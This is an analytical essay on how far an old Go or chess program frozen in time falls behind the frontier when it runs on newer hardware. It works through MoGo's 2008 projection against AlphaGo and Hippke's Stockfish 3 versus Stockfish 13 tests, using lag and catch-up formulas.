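Graphics chips are a bigger obstacle. They run the same instruction on many pieces of data at once, which suits the matrix multiplications inside a neural network. They handle playouts poorly because each playout soon takes a different path, and a program like MoGo would have to be rewritten to run on them at all. Thompson and colleagues put the yearly improvement in the cost of the machines that game programs ran on at about 48% in chess but 117% in Go, perhaps because recent Go programs use graphics chips. (They describe the second figure as a fall in cost, but a cost can't fall by more than 100%, so it presumably means a rise in computing power per dollar.) An old Go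 program confined to ordinary processors would miss much of that improvement.

Much of the growth within graphics chips comes from special units for matrix arithmetic, which Nvidia introduced in 2017 for 16-bit numbers and extended to 32-bit work in 2020. Del Sozzo and colleagues count the later units in their 32-bit trend, although these units use a shortened number format. A program that needs full 32-bit precision would therefore gain less than 31% a year. The 64-bit performance of Nvidia's top chips has fallen since 2022, so a program that depends on 64-bit arithmetic could run slower on a newer chip.

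Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. At a fixed price, its size grew by about 9% a year and the speed at which the chip can read it by about 8%. At that rate, memory speed roughly doubles in ten years, while 16-bit arithmetic gets about thirty times faster. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data will therefore speed up far less than the chip's arithmetic does. An MCTS program's search tree also has to fit in memory. Once the tree reaches the limit built into the program, further playouts can't extend it.

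The 2016 version of the Go program Zen had a similar problem. According to the list of human–computer matches on computer-go.info, it once played on a server with two processors and one graphics chip but ran only seven search threads, because the graphics chip could not serve more.

The most reliable way to estimate the usable gain is to run the frozen program on two similarly priced machines of different ages and count its playouts per second on each. If it runs four times as fast on a machine that is eight years newer, the usable rate is two doublings in eight years, or 0.25 doublings a year, regardless of the machines' specifications.

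### The frontier: about one stone a year

Grace collected several records of Go programs' strength over time, including one from the Ing Cup, a computer tournament held until 2000. The winner could challenge apprentice professionals of about amateur 6 dan, and the organisers offered larger prizes for winning with smaller handicaps. The handicap at which programs could win fell by a little under one stone a year on average, but it dropped from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and stayed the same for three years in another period. The handicaps for the prizes went down in steps of two stones, which made the record look more uneven than the programs' actual improvement.

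A second record tracks Zen's rank on the KGS server, where it played against people and earned an ordinary rank. Grace found that it improved by close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists it at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. This is a slightly faster rate, but the list uses whole ranks and covers only three years. Readers of the post disputed how strong a KGS 5 dan really was, and its author accepted that it might correspond to only about 3 dan in Europe. This affects the estimate of Zen's strength more than the estimate of how fast it improved.

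Because two such different records agree, one stone a year is a reasonable summary of the period. By the European federation's older figures, however, that progress would be worth around 90 Elo a year for a weak program and about 200 for one at 4 dan. A straight line fitted to Elo would therefore give a different prediction from one fitted to grades.

The results of games against people also depend on how well the people know the program. Two of three apprentice professionals lost to HandTalk in 1995 after giving it 13 stones. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur of only 5 kyu, beat the commercial version after giving it 20. He had learned its weaknesses over many games, and according to the list on computer-go.info, such practice can be worth nine stones or more. Monte Carlo programs are harder to exploit this way because their play is partly random, so some of the apparent progress after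 2006 may have come from removing predictable mistakes.

### Larger machines, teams and datasets

The one-stone trend reflects hardware as well as software, because the programs in these records ran on different machines. Grace notes that developers tended to use more powerful machines for important events. Zen ran on eight cores in a small-board match in February 2010, on a cluster of 26 cores in August 2011, and on 44 cores with four graphics chips against the professional Cho Chikun in 2016. At one event in 2011, a version of MoGo used 720 cores for some games and 48 for others.

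Going from 8 cores to 26 is 1.7 doublings. Pachi gained a quarter of a grade per doubling against people. At that rate, the extra cores would add roughly 0.4 of a grade, in a period when Zen's KGS rank rose by about one grade. If each doubling added 0.6 of a grade, the extra cores alone would explain the whole rise.

The largest version of AlphaGo, with 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, had more computing power than any earlier Go program on record, according to Brundage's essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published in March 2016 just before the match against Lee Sedol. Brundage could find no other program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. The version of AlphaGo with 48 processors and one graphics chip was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen. He concluded that AlphaGo's advance on equal hardware was probably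 real but much smaller than its headline results suggested.

That conclusion is right about the largest version of AlphaGo, but the one-chip version is a poor measure of the software because having only one graphics chip held it back. With a second chip, AlphaGo still ran on a single machine but was 557 points stronger. Even if we discount that gain because AlphaGo was tested mainly against its own variants, it was probably well ahead of its rivals.

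Team size and training data changed along with hardware. Brundage counts 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo's team, against one or two for Facebook's program Darkforest, and DeepMind trained the networks on a large set of games from KGS. He recommends tracking several "states of the art", such as the best result from a small team with modest hardware and the best from a large team with a lot of hardware. A projection should therefore compare the frozen program with the frontier for teams and hardware of a similar scale. Extending Zen's trend gives a forecast for the next program by a small team, but an organisation that suddenly spends a hundred times as much can beat that forecast without any change in the underlying rate of software progress.

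### Can a regression separate hardware from software?

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure hardware's contribution from the historical record. They fitted a straight line between the ratings of chess and Go programs and the logarithm of the computing power each program used. Ten times as much computing power was associated with 242 more rating points in chess and 246 in Go, or about 73 and 74 points per doubling. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings in chess and 49% in Go. They treat these percentages as computing power's contribution to performance and the remainder as the contribution of everything else, including better algorithms.

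The method has a serious flaw. Its regression has no separate term for the date, so it cannot distinguish gains from better software from gains from faster hardware. Suppose better software caused all the improvement, while computers happened to double in speed every year. Ratings and computing power would rise together, the line would fit almost perfectly, and the method would attribute nearly all the improvement to computing power.

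If software and hardware both improve steadily, the fitted slope combines them:

fitted points per doubling = a + g/h

Here a is what each hardware doubling adds to a frozen program, g is what better software adds per year, and h is the number of hardware doublings per year, about 0.96 in the Go data. The regression gives only the sum, 74, so we need an experiment on a frozen program to find a.

Thompson and colleagues worked out each Go program's grade from its opponents and handicaps, then converted it to points on the European federation's scale, where grades are usually 100 points apart. Their "Elo" points in Go are therefore probably hundredths of a grade, and their overall trend of 84 points a year would be 0.84 of a grade, close to what Grace found. On this reading, Pachi's gain of a quarter of a grade per doubling against people makes a equal to 25, so hardware accounts for about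 a third of the 74 points. If we instead use the 0.63 of a grade that Laskos measured for Crazy Stone on a PC, in games against itself, hardware accounts for 63 of the 74. The regression is compatible with both estimates.

Also, the percentages measure how closely the programs cluster around the line, not a share of progress. Ratings inferred from a few handicap games will scatter widely whatever caused the improvement, and a typical Go program was about 400 points away from the line. To estimate hardware's share, we can multiply the fitted gain by the growth in computing power, which gives 71 points a year out of the 84, or about 85%. This is only a rough check, because the two trends cover somewhat different periods. The same calculation for chess gives about 90%. The 49% for Go thus reflects noisy ratings more than software. Grace also estimated that hardware accounted for around half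 of Go's progress, but she used measured gains from doubling, so the agreement between the two figures is largely a coincidence.

The paper's supplement includes a stricter test, which removes the shared upward trend by relating the change in rating from one program to the next to the change in computing power. In Go, the gain for ten times the computing power fell only a little, to 209 points, but in chess it fell to 93, with a standard error of 55, and computing power explained just 3% of the variation. Thompson and colleagues reply that this test is demanding because programmers may need time to exploit new hardware. That is a fair point, but it implies that the programs changed too. The Go result doesn't isolate hardware either, because successive entries are often different programs, and a well-funded team is likely to have both a larger machine and better software.

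To show that computing power improves performance, the paper relies on experiments by engineers and the large sums people have spent on hardware. These are good reasons to think that the effect is positive, but they don't establish its size. The paper's conclusion attributes the gains to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". The slope is therefore useful for projecting the frontier if its machines keep growing as before, but using it to project a frozen program's gains from hardware would wrongly include the effect of software changes that the program doesn't have.

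### From yearly rates to a lag

Two simple formulas combine the trends, with both kinds of progress expressed in doublings. Let h be the number of hardware doublings per year. Let s be the equivalent number for software, so that s is 1 if this year's programs need only half as much computing power as last year's to play equally well. Suppose the program was the strongest in the world when it was frozen T years ago.

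The frontier has advanced by the equivalent of (s + h) × T doublings. The frozen program, on the new hardware, has advanced by h × T. To find the lag, L, we look for the earlier date at which the frontier had advanced by the same amount:

(s + h) × (T − L) = h × T

L = T × s / (s + h)

The catch-up time, C, is how much longer hardware must keep improving before the frozen program reaches the frontier's present strength:

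h × (T + C) = (s + h) × T

C = T × s / h

If hardware doubles every two years (h = 0.5) and software adds 0.75 doublings a year, the frozen program gains 5 doublings from hardware over ten years. The frontier gains 1.25 doublings a year, so it reached that level after four years, and the frozen program is six years behind. Software has put the frontier 7.5 doublings ahead, a compute multiplier of about 180. With hardware gains alone, the frozen program would need 15 more years to reach the frontier's year-ten level.

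The lag can never exceed T, the time since the program was frozen, but the catch-up time has no upper limit. If hardware stopped improving, the lag would equal T and the catch-up time would be infinite.

Researchers rarely measure s directly. If the frontier gains F grades a year and the frozen program gains a grades per doubling, then s + h = F/a, so s = F/a − h. The table applies this to a Go program after ten years, with the frontier gaining one grade a year and hardware doubling every two years.

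| Frozen program's gain per doubling | s | Lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 grade | 3.5 | 8.8 years | 70 years |
| 0.5 grade | 1.5 | 7.5 years | 30 years |
| 0.75 grade | 0.83 | 6.3 years | 17 years |

The lag changes by only two and a half years across this range, while the catch-up time changes fourfold. A forecaster who isn't sure how much a doubling helps can still give a useful estimate of the lag, but should be much less confident about the catch-up time.

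Since the one-grade trend includes the move to larger machines, the s in this table counts some of that extra spending as software. When the two growth rates are known separately, we can keep h for the frontier's hardware and write k for the doublings per year that the frozen program can actually use:

L = T × (1 − k / (s + h))

Suppose software adds 0.75 doublings a year and the computing power of the frontier's machines grows at the historical Go rate of 0.96 doublings a year. If the frozen program gets the same machines and can use them fully, it lags by 4.4 years after ten years. If it only gets machines of constant price, with k = 0.5, it lags by 7.1 years. The 2.7-year difference comes entirely from the frontier's growing spending on hardware. The same formula covers a program that can't use all of its new hardware, since that also lowers k.

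### When the returns flatten

The formulas assume that both rates stay constant and that the compute multiplier between two programs is the same at every scale. The second assumption often fails. In the experiments with Pachi and Fuego, Pachi needed more computing power than Fuego to play equally well on a slow machine but less on a fast one. A multiplier measured on old hardware can therefore be far too small for new hardware.

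The formulas still hold under diminishing returns if better software acts exactly like extra hardware. The old and new programs then move along the same curve, and the lag is the same whether that curve is straight or bends. The formulas start to fail when the frozen program's curve flattens while the frontier keeps rising, as happened in Go. The old program then needs an ever larger multiple of the new program's computing power to match it, and beyond some point no amount is enough.

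The next table shows how much this can matter if hardware doubles every two years and the frontier gains 100 Elo a year. In the straight-line case, each doubling adds 100 Elo to the frozen program, so s and h are both 0.5. In the flattening case, as in the earlier example, the first doubling adds 100 Elo and the gain per doubling halves every five doublings, which limits the total gain to about 770 Elo.

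| Years since freezing | Lag, straight line | Lag, flattening | Catch-up, straight line | Catch-up, flattening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 years | 2.7 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 7 | 3.5 years | 4.0 years | 7 years | 27 years |
| 10 | 5.0 years | 6.1 years | 10 years | never |
| 20 | 10.0 years | 14.2 years | 20 years | never |

After five years the two lags are almost the same, but the catch-up time has doubled. By the tenth year the frontier is 1,000 points above the starting level, which is beyond the frozen program's ceiling, so the program can never reach it.

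When someone has measured the program's curve, it is better to use that than the formulas. We work out how many usable doublings the new hardware provides, read the program's projected strength from the curve, and look up when the frontier first reached that strength. If the projection goes beyond the largest search anyone has tested, we give one result for a curve that keeps rising and another for one that levels off.

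Looking up a date also avoids assuming that the frontier improves smoothly, though an irregular record can make the date ambiguous. If the frozen program's projected strength matches a level at which the frontier stayed for three years, as the Ing record once did, any lag within a three-year range fits the definition. The projection should then include both ends of the range and the strength difference.

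## A worked projection: MoGo from 2008 to 2016

MoGo is a good test of the formulas because somebody made a dated projection for it. On 7 August 2008, at the US Go Congress in Portland, it beat Myungwan Kim, an 8-dan professional, in a full-board game with nine handicap stones. Garlock (2008), in *Computer Beats Pro at U.S. Go Congress*, reports that MoGo won by 1.5 points and ran on 800 processors of a borrowed European supercomputer, with a combined speed of 15 teraflops (15 trillion calculations a second). Kim put MoGo's strength at "two or maybe three dan" and said that he would find even an eight-stone game difficult.

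Later games roughly support him. According to the list of matches on computer-go.info, Kim gave MoGo seven stones on 21 September and won twice. Chun-Hsun Chou, a 9-dan professional, won at the same handicap six days later, and then won three games out of four in February 2009. So MoGo won one of seven games at that handicap. That score corresponds to a deficit of about 310 Elo, or one and a half stones, which suggests that MoGo needed about eight and a half stones for an even game. Seven games are too few to distinguish that from eight stones, and the program may have changed between them.

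The August machine is described in the list as 800 nodes with four cores each, or 3,200 cores in total. A total of 800 cores is more likely, because the machine for the September games is listed as 200 four-core nodes, and people who attended the match also reported 800 cores. If the August machine did have 3,200 cores, MoGo had two more doublings than this projection assumes.

### Hearn's 32 years

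Bob Hearn, a researcher at Dartmouth College, watched the match and then posted a short calculation to the computer-go mailing list:

1. One of MoGo's programmers had said that doubling the computation gave a 63% win rate against the baseline version, and that this had held so far as computing power grew.
2. Hearn took 63% to be an advantage of about half a stone, so gaining a whole stone takes two doublings, or four times the computing power.
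3. If computing power doubles every two years, that takes about four years.
4. Kim expected a hard game at eight stones, so MoGo had about eight stones to gain. At four years each, a comparable supercomputer would be as strong as Kim in 32 years, which is 2040.

If each stone requires four times the computing power, eight stones require 4⁸, or about 65,000, times as much. If an eight-stone handicap instead offsets seven and a half grades, the projection becomes 30 years, but the other inputs are uncertain by much more than this half-grade difference.

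Hearn acknowledged that he was optimistic in assuming the 63% would continue indefinitely, especially against opponents other than a weaker copy of MoGo, and pessimistic in assuming no improvement in Monte Carlo methods. He guessed, though, that better algorithms would shorten the wait by only "maybe a decade". The answer still surprised him, because ten years seemed intuitively reasonable.

Another member of the list replied that the result depended heavily on the doubling time. If computing power doubles every 18 months, gaining a stone takes three years and the total falls to 24 years. The member also pointed out that supercomputers with 65,000 or even 128,000 processors already existed. These had 80 to 160 times as many processors as MoGo used, and at Hearn's rate would have added more than three stones immediately if MoGo could have used them efficiently. With some better algorithms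 as well, the member expected a computer to be within range of professionals in closer to ten years than 32.

The 32 and 24 years are for a frozen MoGo on machines of the same class, while the ten years allows for new programs and much larger machines. When Hearn posted his calculation again in February 2009, he was asking how long it would be until a computer beat any professional in an even game, using the best programs and machines of the time. AlphaGo did that in October 2015, less than seven years later, when it beat the 2-dan professional Fan Hui. This doesn't refute the 32-year estimate for MoGo, because AlphaGo was a different program.

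### What eight years of hardware would add

Suppose we run MoGo as it was in August 2008 on a comparable machine from 2016. The Lee Sedol match took place seven years and seven months after Kim's game, which we round to eight years. In that time, computing power doubles four times if it doubles every two years, or 5.3 times if it doubles every 18 months. At half a stone per doubling, the new hardware adds 2 to 2.7 stones.

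The half stone is the weakest number here. In 2008, MoGo's developers, Gelly, Hoock and colleagues, reported in *The Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Planning* that MoGo won 62% of games against an earlier release of itself when it had twice the base time, and 74% when it had four times as much. Those games were apparently on the small 9 by 9 board. On the full board, nine machines beat one in about 84% of games. That works out at 90 Elo per doubling, which is almost exactly equivalent to the 63% win rate that Hearn used, but the 84% result has a wide margin of error of more than five percentage points.

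Both tests were much smaller in scale than the match. Bourki and colleagues later found that MoGo's win rate from a doubling of simulations on the full board had fallen to 58.5% by 256,000 simulations per move. The supercomputer probably ran more than that, since even 100 simulations a second on each core would give 800,000 in ten seconds. Hearn's conversion may also be too generous. It implies about 184 Elo per stone, whereas Silver and colleagues equate one amateur dan grade on KGS with roughly 230 Elo, which would make a 63% win rate worth 0.4 of a stone.

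On the day of the 2008 match, Kim also played some fast games against MoGo. He won when MoGo took nine and eleven stones, and lost by 3.5 points when it took twelve and the time limit was 15 minutes. Garlock describes the main game as a one-hour game, so MoGo had about four times as long in that game and needed about three fewer stones. That would make each doubling of time worth about one and a half stones, but these were single games, and the shorter limit affected Kim as well.

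Crazy Stone's results suggest a much smaller gain. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* records that it beat a 4-dan professional with eight stones, running on an eight-core personal computer. The professional, Kaori Aoba, lost to it again in December with seven stones. At a third of a stone per professional grade, Aoba was one and a third stones weaker than Kim, so Crazy Stone was at about MoGo's level with a hundredth as many cores. A hundredfold difference is 6.6 doublings, or 3.3 stones at Hearn's rate. Either Crazy Stone's software was more than three stones better, or each doubling of MoGo's hardware added much less than half a stone.

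MoGo would also gain less if the doublings came as extra cores. Gelly and colleagues estimated that on the small board four cores were worth only about three.

### The frontier and the gap

Grace's records suggest that the best Go programs improve by one stone a year, which would be eight stones from 2008 to 2016. The frozen MoGo gains 2 to 2.7 stones from better hardware over the same period, so it ends up 5.3 to 6 stones behind. At one stone a year, that is a lag of 5.3 to 6 years, so MoGo on 2016 hardware would play like the best program of 2010 or early 2011.

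The next table shows the same calculation with smaller gains per doubling. The smallest is a quarter of a stone, which is what Pachi gained against people. A 58.5% win rate converts to nearly the same figure at 230 Elo per stone. In each range, the first number is for 18-month doublings and the second is for two-year doublings.

| Gain per doubling | Added by hardware | Gap in stones, and lag in years | Catch-up time from 2016 |
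|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 stone | 2.7 to 2.0 stones | 5.3 to 6.0 | 16 to 24 years |
| 0.4 stone | 2.1 to 1.6 stones | 5.9 to 6.4 | 22 to 32 years |
| 0.25 stone | 1.3 to 1.0 stones | 6.7 to 7.0 | 40 to 56 years |

The top row gives catch-up dates of 2032 and 2040, the same as the two answers on the mailing list. They match because eight stones of progress would bring the frontier of 2016 exactly to Kim's level, the target Hearn had set for MoGo. The lower rows are more realistic for a program with falling returns. At a quarter of a stone per doubling, the catch-up date is 24 to 32 years later than in the top row, but the lag grows by less than a year and a half.

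### Comparing the projection with AlphaGo

If the best Go program in 2016 were eight stones stronger than MoGo was in August 2008, it would play Kim on even terms. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five even games against Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional, and won four, so the projected date was right to within a few months.

This checks only the frontier figure in the subtraction. The 2 to 2.7 stones for MoGo on new hardware and the resulting gap are both calculated. Nobody appears to have played the 2008 MoGo on 2016 hardware against AlphaGo, and the list on computer-go.info has no MoGo games after July 2013.

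AlphaGo also did somewhat better than the projection. Winning four games out of five corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo, or one grade at the KGS rate, and Lee's professional grade was one above Kim's. With the seven and a half grades between MoGo and Kim, the total gain is about nine grades. Five games are too few to measure AlphaGo's lead with any precision, but if the total is right, the frozen MoGo would have been six or seven stones behind AlphaGo.

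Pachi offers an indirect check on the gap. Silver and colleagues describe it as a 2-dan program on KGS, close to Kim's estimate for MoGo. In their tests, the single-machine AlphaGo of 2015 gave Pachi four stones and won 99% of the games. The handicap is worth three and a half grades and the 99% win rate about the same, so Pachi was around seven grades behind. If MoGo in 2008 was as strong as Pachi, 2 to 2.7 extra stones would leave it 4.3 to 5 grades behind the single-machine version, and further behind the stronger program that played Lee. This is compatible with the projection, but it depends on one professional's impression of MoGo's rank. The conversion from Elo to grades is also doubtful for games between programs, because Pachi's developers found that a stone was worth far less Elo in such games.

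### Agreement through a sudden jump

The projection assumes steady progress, but progress looks much less regular in this list of some of the games that programs won against professionals of 8 or 9 dan.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 stones |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Chun-Hsun Chou, 9 dan | 7 stones |
| December 2011 | Zen | Meiko Tei, 9 dan | 6 stones |
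| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 5 stones, then 4 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, 9 dan | none |
| March 2016 | Zen | Koichi Kobayashi, 9 dan | 3 stones |

Between early 2012 and early 2016, the small-team programs gained only about one stone by this measure. Brundage also noted a slowdown in their KGS ranks, followed by a burst of progress shortly before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first victory. Zen won with three stones just over a week after the Lee match ended. Zen had then gained a little over five stones on MoGo's estimated 2008 level in seven and a half years, or 0.7 a year. Without DeepMind's project, the projection of one stone a year would have been more than two stones too high for March 2016.

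AlphaGo's hardware explains some of its lead over Zen. Silver and colleagues report that the version running on a cluster won 77% of games against the single-machine version. That is a difference of about 210 Elo, or 0.9 of a grade, and is probably an overestimate because both sides were AlphaGo. Even the single-machine version won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen while giving them four stones, which puts it between four and five grades above them. The cluster therefore added at most a stone, and most of the jump came from the networks and their training, though one machine with eight graphics chips was already more than most Go programmers used.

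Thinking time mattered as well. The day before the match, Brundage took DeepMind's ratings for AlphaGo on different numbers of graphics chips, measured in games at two seconds per move, and extended the trend to the equivalent of about five minutes per move. He got a rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee's level, assuming no improvement in the software. The match can't test this projection because DeepMind had kept improving the program.

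The uneven record also changes the lag. On a 2016 supercomputer, the frozen MoGo would need about 5.3 to 6 stones against Kim, or a third of a stone more against a 9-dan professional. Zen first won at about that level between August 2011, when it beat a 6-dan professional with five stones, and March 2012. Based on those dates, the lag in March 2016 is 4 to 4.6 years, instead of the 5.3 to 6 years that steady progress implies. A program can win a single game at a handicap slightly too small for it, so the true dates might be later and the lag shorter.

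But Zen used only 22 to 26 cores in those games. If MoGo had to run on a 2016 machine with 26 cores instead of 800, it would lose about five doublings, or two and a half stones at Hearn's rate. That would cancel nearly all its gain from eight years of faster hardware, so it would play at about its 2008 strength, and its lag would be close to the full eight years.

### Which trend a forecaster would have used in 2008

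The rate of one stone a year comes partly from Zen's rise on KGS between 2009 and 2013, which nobody could have known in 2008. The older evidence, from the Ing Cup challenge games, was available by then. The handicap at which programs could win those games had fallen from 17 stones in 1991 to 11 in 1997. But the programs of 1998, 1999 and 2000 lost all nine games they played with a nine-stone handicap, so a careful forecaster might have concluded that the trend had ended.

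People at the match compared it instead with the last such high-profile game, in 1997, when the 1-dan professional Janice Kim gave Handtalk 25 stones and still won (Hearn, 2008, *Computer beats pro at US Go Congress*). She won "by only a few points", according to Müller's *Computer Go Game Records*, so 25 stones was close to the right handicap for that game. Yet a few months later Handtalk beat two apprentice professionals with an 11-stone handicap. The two results imply strengths more than a dozen grades apart for the same program, so the estimated rate of progress from 1997 to 2008 depends on which one we start from.

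David Doshay, the programmer who had suggested the match with Kim, thought progress was faster still. He told Garlock that programs had improved by nine stones in a year and that he expected the next nine to "fall quickly".

The table applies the eight-year method to the three longer records. It uses Hearn's half stone per doubling for MoGo throughout.

| Record available in August 2008 | Stones per year | Frontier level with Kim | MoGo's gap in 2016 | MoGo's lag in 2016 |
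|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handtalk's wins with 11 stones in 1997, to MoGo | 0.5 | 2023 | about 2 stones | 3 to 4 years |
| Ing Cup challenge games, 1991 to 1997 | 1 | 2016 | 5.3 to 6 stones | 5.3 to 6 years |
| Janice Kim's 25-stone game in 1997, to MoGo | 1.75 | 2013 | 11 to 12 stones | 6.5 to 7 years |

The middle row matches AlphaGo's date, but in 2008 there was no strong reason to prefer it to the other two. Most of the recent progress had come in the few years since programmers adopted Monte Carlo methods, and no one could tell from a ten-year average how long that pace would last. A forecaster who gave all three rows some weight would have projected a gap of two to twelve stones and a lag of three to seven years.

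## Tests of old chess programs given more computing power

Nobody appears to have measured how well the 2008 MoGo would play on a later machine, but people have done this for several old chess programs. Many old chess programs still run on current computers. Since the mid-to-late 1990s, chess programs have used standard protocols, so a script can run thousands of games between two of them. Rating lists link old versions to new ones through common opponents.

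Chess may be an unusual case, though. A reader of Christiano's 2021 post on chess programs objected that these programs had improved through many small tricks, whereas in other fields one paper can cut the computing power needed to solve a problem by many orders of magnitude. Go programs improved in at least two large jumps, first with Monte Carlo tree search and then with neural networks, so an old Go program may fall behind less evenly than an old chess program.

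### Christiano's two tests

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He proposed taking a leading program from each of two distant years and running two tests:

1. Run the old program on its original hardware, and find how little computing power the new program needs to beat it.
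2. Run the new program on its own hardware, and find how much computing power the old program needs to compete with it.

Suppose the new program can win with 1% of the old machine's power, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new machine's power to win. Better software is then worth a factor of 100 in computing power at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new level. Christiano would attribute the difference to adaptation. He adds that the smaller factor may understate software progress, because programmers have mostly stopped optimizing for very slow machines.

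A projection for a frozen program needs the larger factor, because it estimates what the old program can do on new hardware, but the smaller factor is much easier to measure.

Christiano suggested comparing the version of Fritz that won the 1995 computer world championship with a version of Stockfish that had recently won a major computer chess tournament. He wanted to match the old machine's memory and to leave out opening books and endgame tables (stored solutions for positions with few pieces) if building them took more computing power than the old program's developers could have used. He also wanted a third program as a check on the head-to-head results.

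### A match too one-sided to measure

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke tested an old program, Rebel 6, on a modern computer. He had wanted to use Fritz from 1997, but versions before 2001 used a private interface, and he found no converter for it. He chose Rebel 6 because its author had adapted it to the modern protocol and it was among the strongest programs of its era. Rebel 6 played a recent Stockfish overnight and lost all 1,000 games.

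Because Rebel lost every game, the results give only a lower limit on the gap. If its true expected score had been 0.3%, which corresponds to a deficit of about 1,000 Elo, it would have had at most a one-in-twenty chance of losing every game. The real deficit was therefore probably larger than 1,000 Elo.

Hippke considered slowing Stockfish down until the games were close, but that would have been a different experiment. A better solution is a series of programs from Rebel up to Stockfish, each a few hundred rating points stronger than the last. CCRL, a group of testers who publish ratings of chess programs, advises its members to avoid matches between programs more than about 400 points apart.

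The short games also limited how much Rebel could gain from the modern machine. The published settings allow roughly two seconds per move, while a traditional tournament game allows about three minutes. A computer 90 times as fast would barely make up for that difference.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Hippke then tested a smaller gap, between Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. He compared a good processor costing under $1,000 from each year. Stockfish examined about 10 million positions a second on the 2013 chip and 78 million on the 2021 chip, so the newer chip was about eight times as fast. He gave the programs different amounts of time to imitate differences in hardware speed.

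Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13. Giving it eight times as much, which matches the actual growth in hardware over the period, raised its rating by 189 Elo.

Hippke compared the 189 points with two estimates of the gap between the versions. CCRL's list of fast games gave 379 points. The Stockfish project's own tests gave 631, which he thought exaggerated the gap because those tests match Stockfish against itself. Since 189 is 50% of 379 and 30% of 631, he concluded that hardware accounted for 30 to 50% of progress in chess and software for the rest.

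That calculation wrongly assumes that the gaps include the hardware improvement, as they would if Stockfish 3 had been rated on a 2013 machine and Stockfish 13 on a 2021 machine. CCRL's testers adjust their time limits so that every game is equivalent to one on the same reference processor. In *CCRL Blitz conditions*, Ferdy quotes the limit for the fast games as two minutes plus one second per move on an Intel i7-4770K, which is also Hippke's 2013 chip. The 379 points are therefore a software gap on equal hardware, and the hardware gain has to be added to them.

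The same is probably true of the 631 points. NCM, a site that tests Stockfish, plays each development version 20,000 times against Stockfish 7 and lists the results separately for each computer, which suggests that both versions run on the same machine. If the project's tests worked the same way, the total improvement was 631 + 189 = 820 points.

Hippke's two results also give a third estimate. Eight times the computing power is three doublings, so Stockfish 3 gained 63 Elo per doubling. It took five doublings to match Stockfish 13, which at that rate would close a gap of 315 Elo.

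| Estimate of the software gap | Software gap | Hardware gain | Total | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish project's tests | 631 | 189 | 820 | 23% |
| CCRL list | 379 | 189 | 568 | 33% |
| Five doublings at 63 Elo | 315 | 189 | 504 | 38% |

The last estimate fits Hippke's games best. The first three doublings of computing power added only 63 points each. The final two would have had to add 95 each to produce a gap of 379 points, or 221 each to produce a gap of 631. Gains from extra computing power normally shrink, so the gap in his games was probably no more than about 315 points, which would put hardware's share at a little under 40%.

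All three shares assume that Stockfish 13's lead is the same on the 2013 and 2021 machines, which Hippke did not test.

### How far to trust the factor of 32

Hippke puts the factor between 30 and 35, but establishing such a narrow range would take nearly 4,000 games, even with many draws. He recommends at least 100 games per setting and does not report how many he played in total. With 100 games, 60 of them draws, the margin of error is about 45 Elo. At 63 Elo per doubling, that would put the factor between about 20 and 52.

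The games were also very fast, with 30 seconds or less for the whole game. Hippke assumed that longer games would give the same result, but he didn't have time to check. His text refers to Stockfish 13, while his example command runs a file named for Stockfish 14. The command also gives the newer program twice as much time as the old one, the opposite of what the test requires. It may only be meant to illustrate the format.

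Extra time also helps a program more than an equivalent processor upgrade. The 2021 chip has 16 cores and the 2013 chip has four, so much of the eightfold improvement came from extra cores, which a search program can't use perfectly. Stockfish 3 might therefore gain less than 189 points on the actual 2021 chip.

Stockfish has used a small neural network to evaluate positions since version 12. The network's weights come from training on modern computers, so part of what the test counts as better software depended on computing power that the developers of Stockfish 3 did not have. Christiano had intended to use a version earlier than 12.

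### The lag in chess

With five doublings from software and three from hardware over eight years, the formulas for the lag and the catch-up time give:

L = 8 × 5 / (5 + 3) = 5 years

C = 8 × 5 / 3 ≈ 13 years

On a 2021 computer, Stockfish 3 would play about as well as the best program of 2016 did on 2016 hardware. With no changes to its code, it would reach the 2021 frontier in about 2034. If the factor is 20, the lag is 4.7 years and the catch-up time is 11.5 years. If it is 52, the lag is 5.2 years and the catch-up time is 15 years. These figures assume that Stockfish 3 was at the frontier in 2013 and that hardware keeps improving at the same rate.

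The MoGo projection also covered eight years. It gave a lag of 5.3 to 6 years assuming a gain of half a stone per doubling of computing power, or close to 7 years assuming a quarter of a stone. The chess results therefore give some support to the lower end of the Go range.

### An older program on a 2000s computer

An earlier version of CCRL's rating list seems to include an old program tested on much newer hardware. Fritz 5.32, a leading program at the end of 1998, had a rating of 2,642, based on 2,132 games that CCRL's testers had played since 2005, with time limits equivalent to four minutes for 40 moves on a 2.4 GHz Athlon. michiguel posted this entry in January 2009 in *Hardware vs Software*, a forum debate. It contradicts Hippke, who thought CCRL had rated Fritz 5.32 on a Pentium 90 and found no old program on the list that had run on modern hardware.

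michiguel put Fritz 622 points behind Rybka, the strongest program of 2008, on the same hardware. That is a software gap for ten years. The participants could not agree on the hardware gain, because they disagreed about how much faster computers had become.

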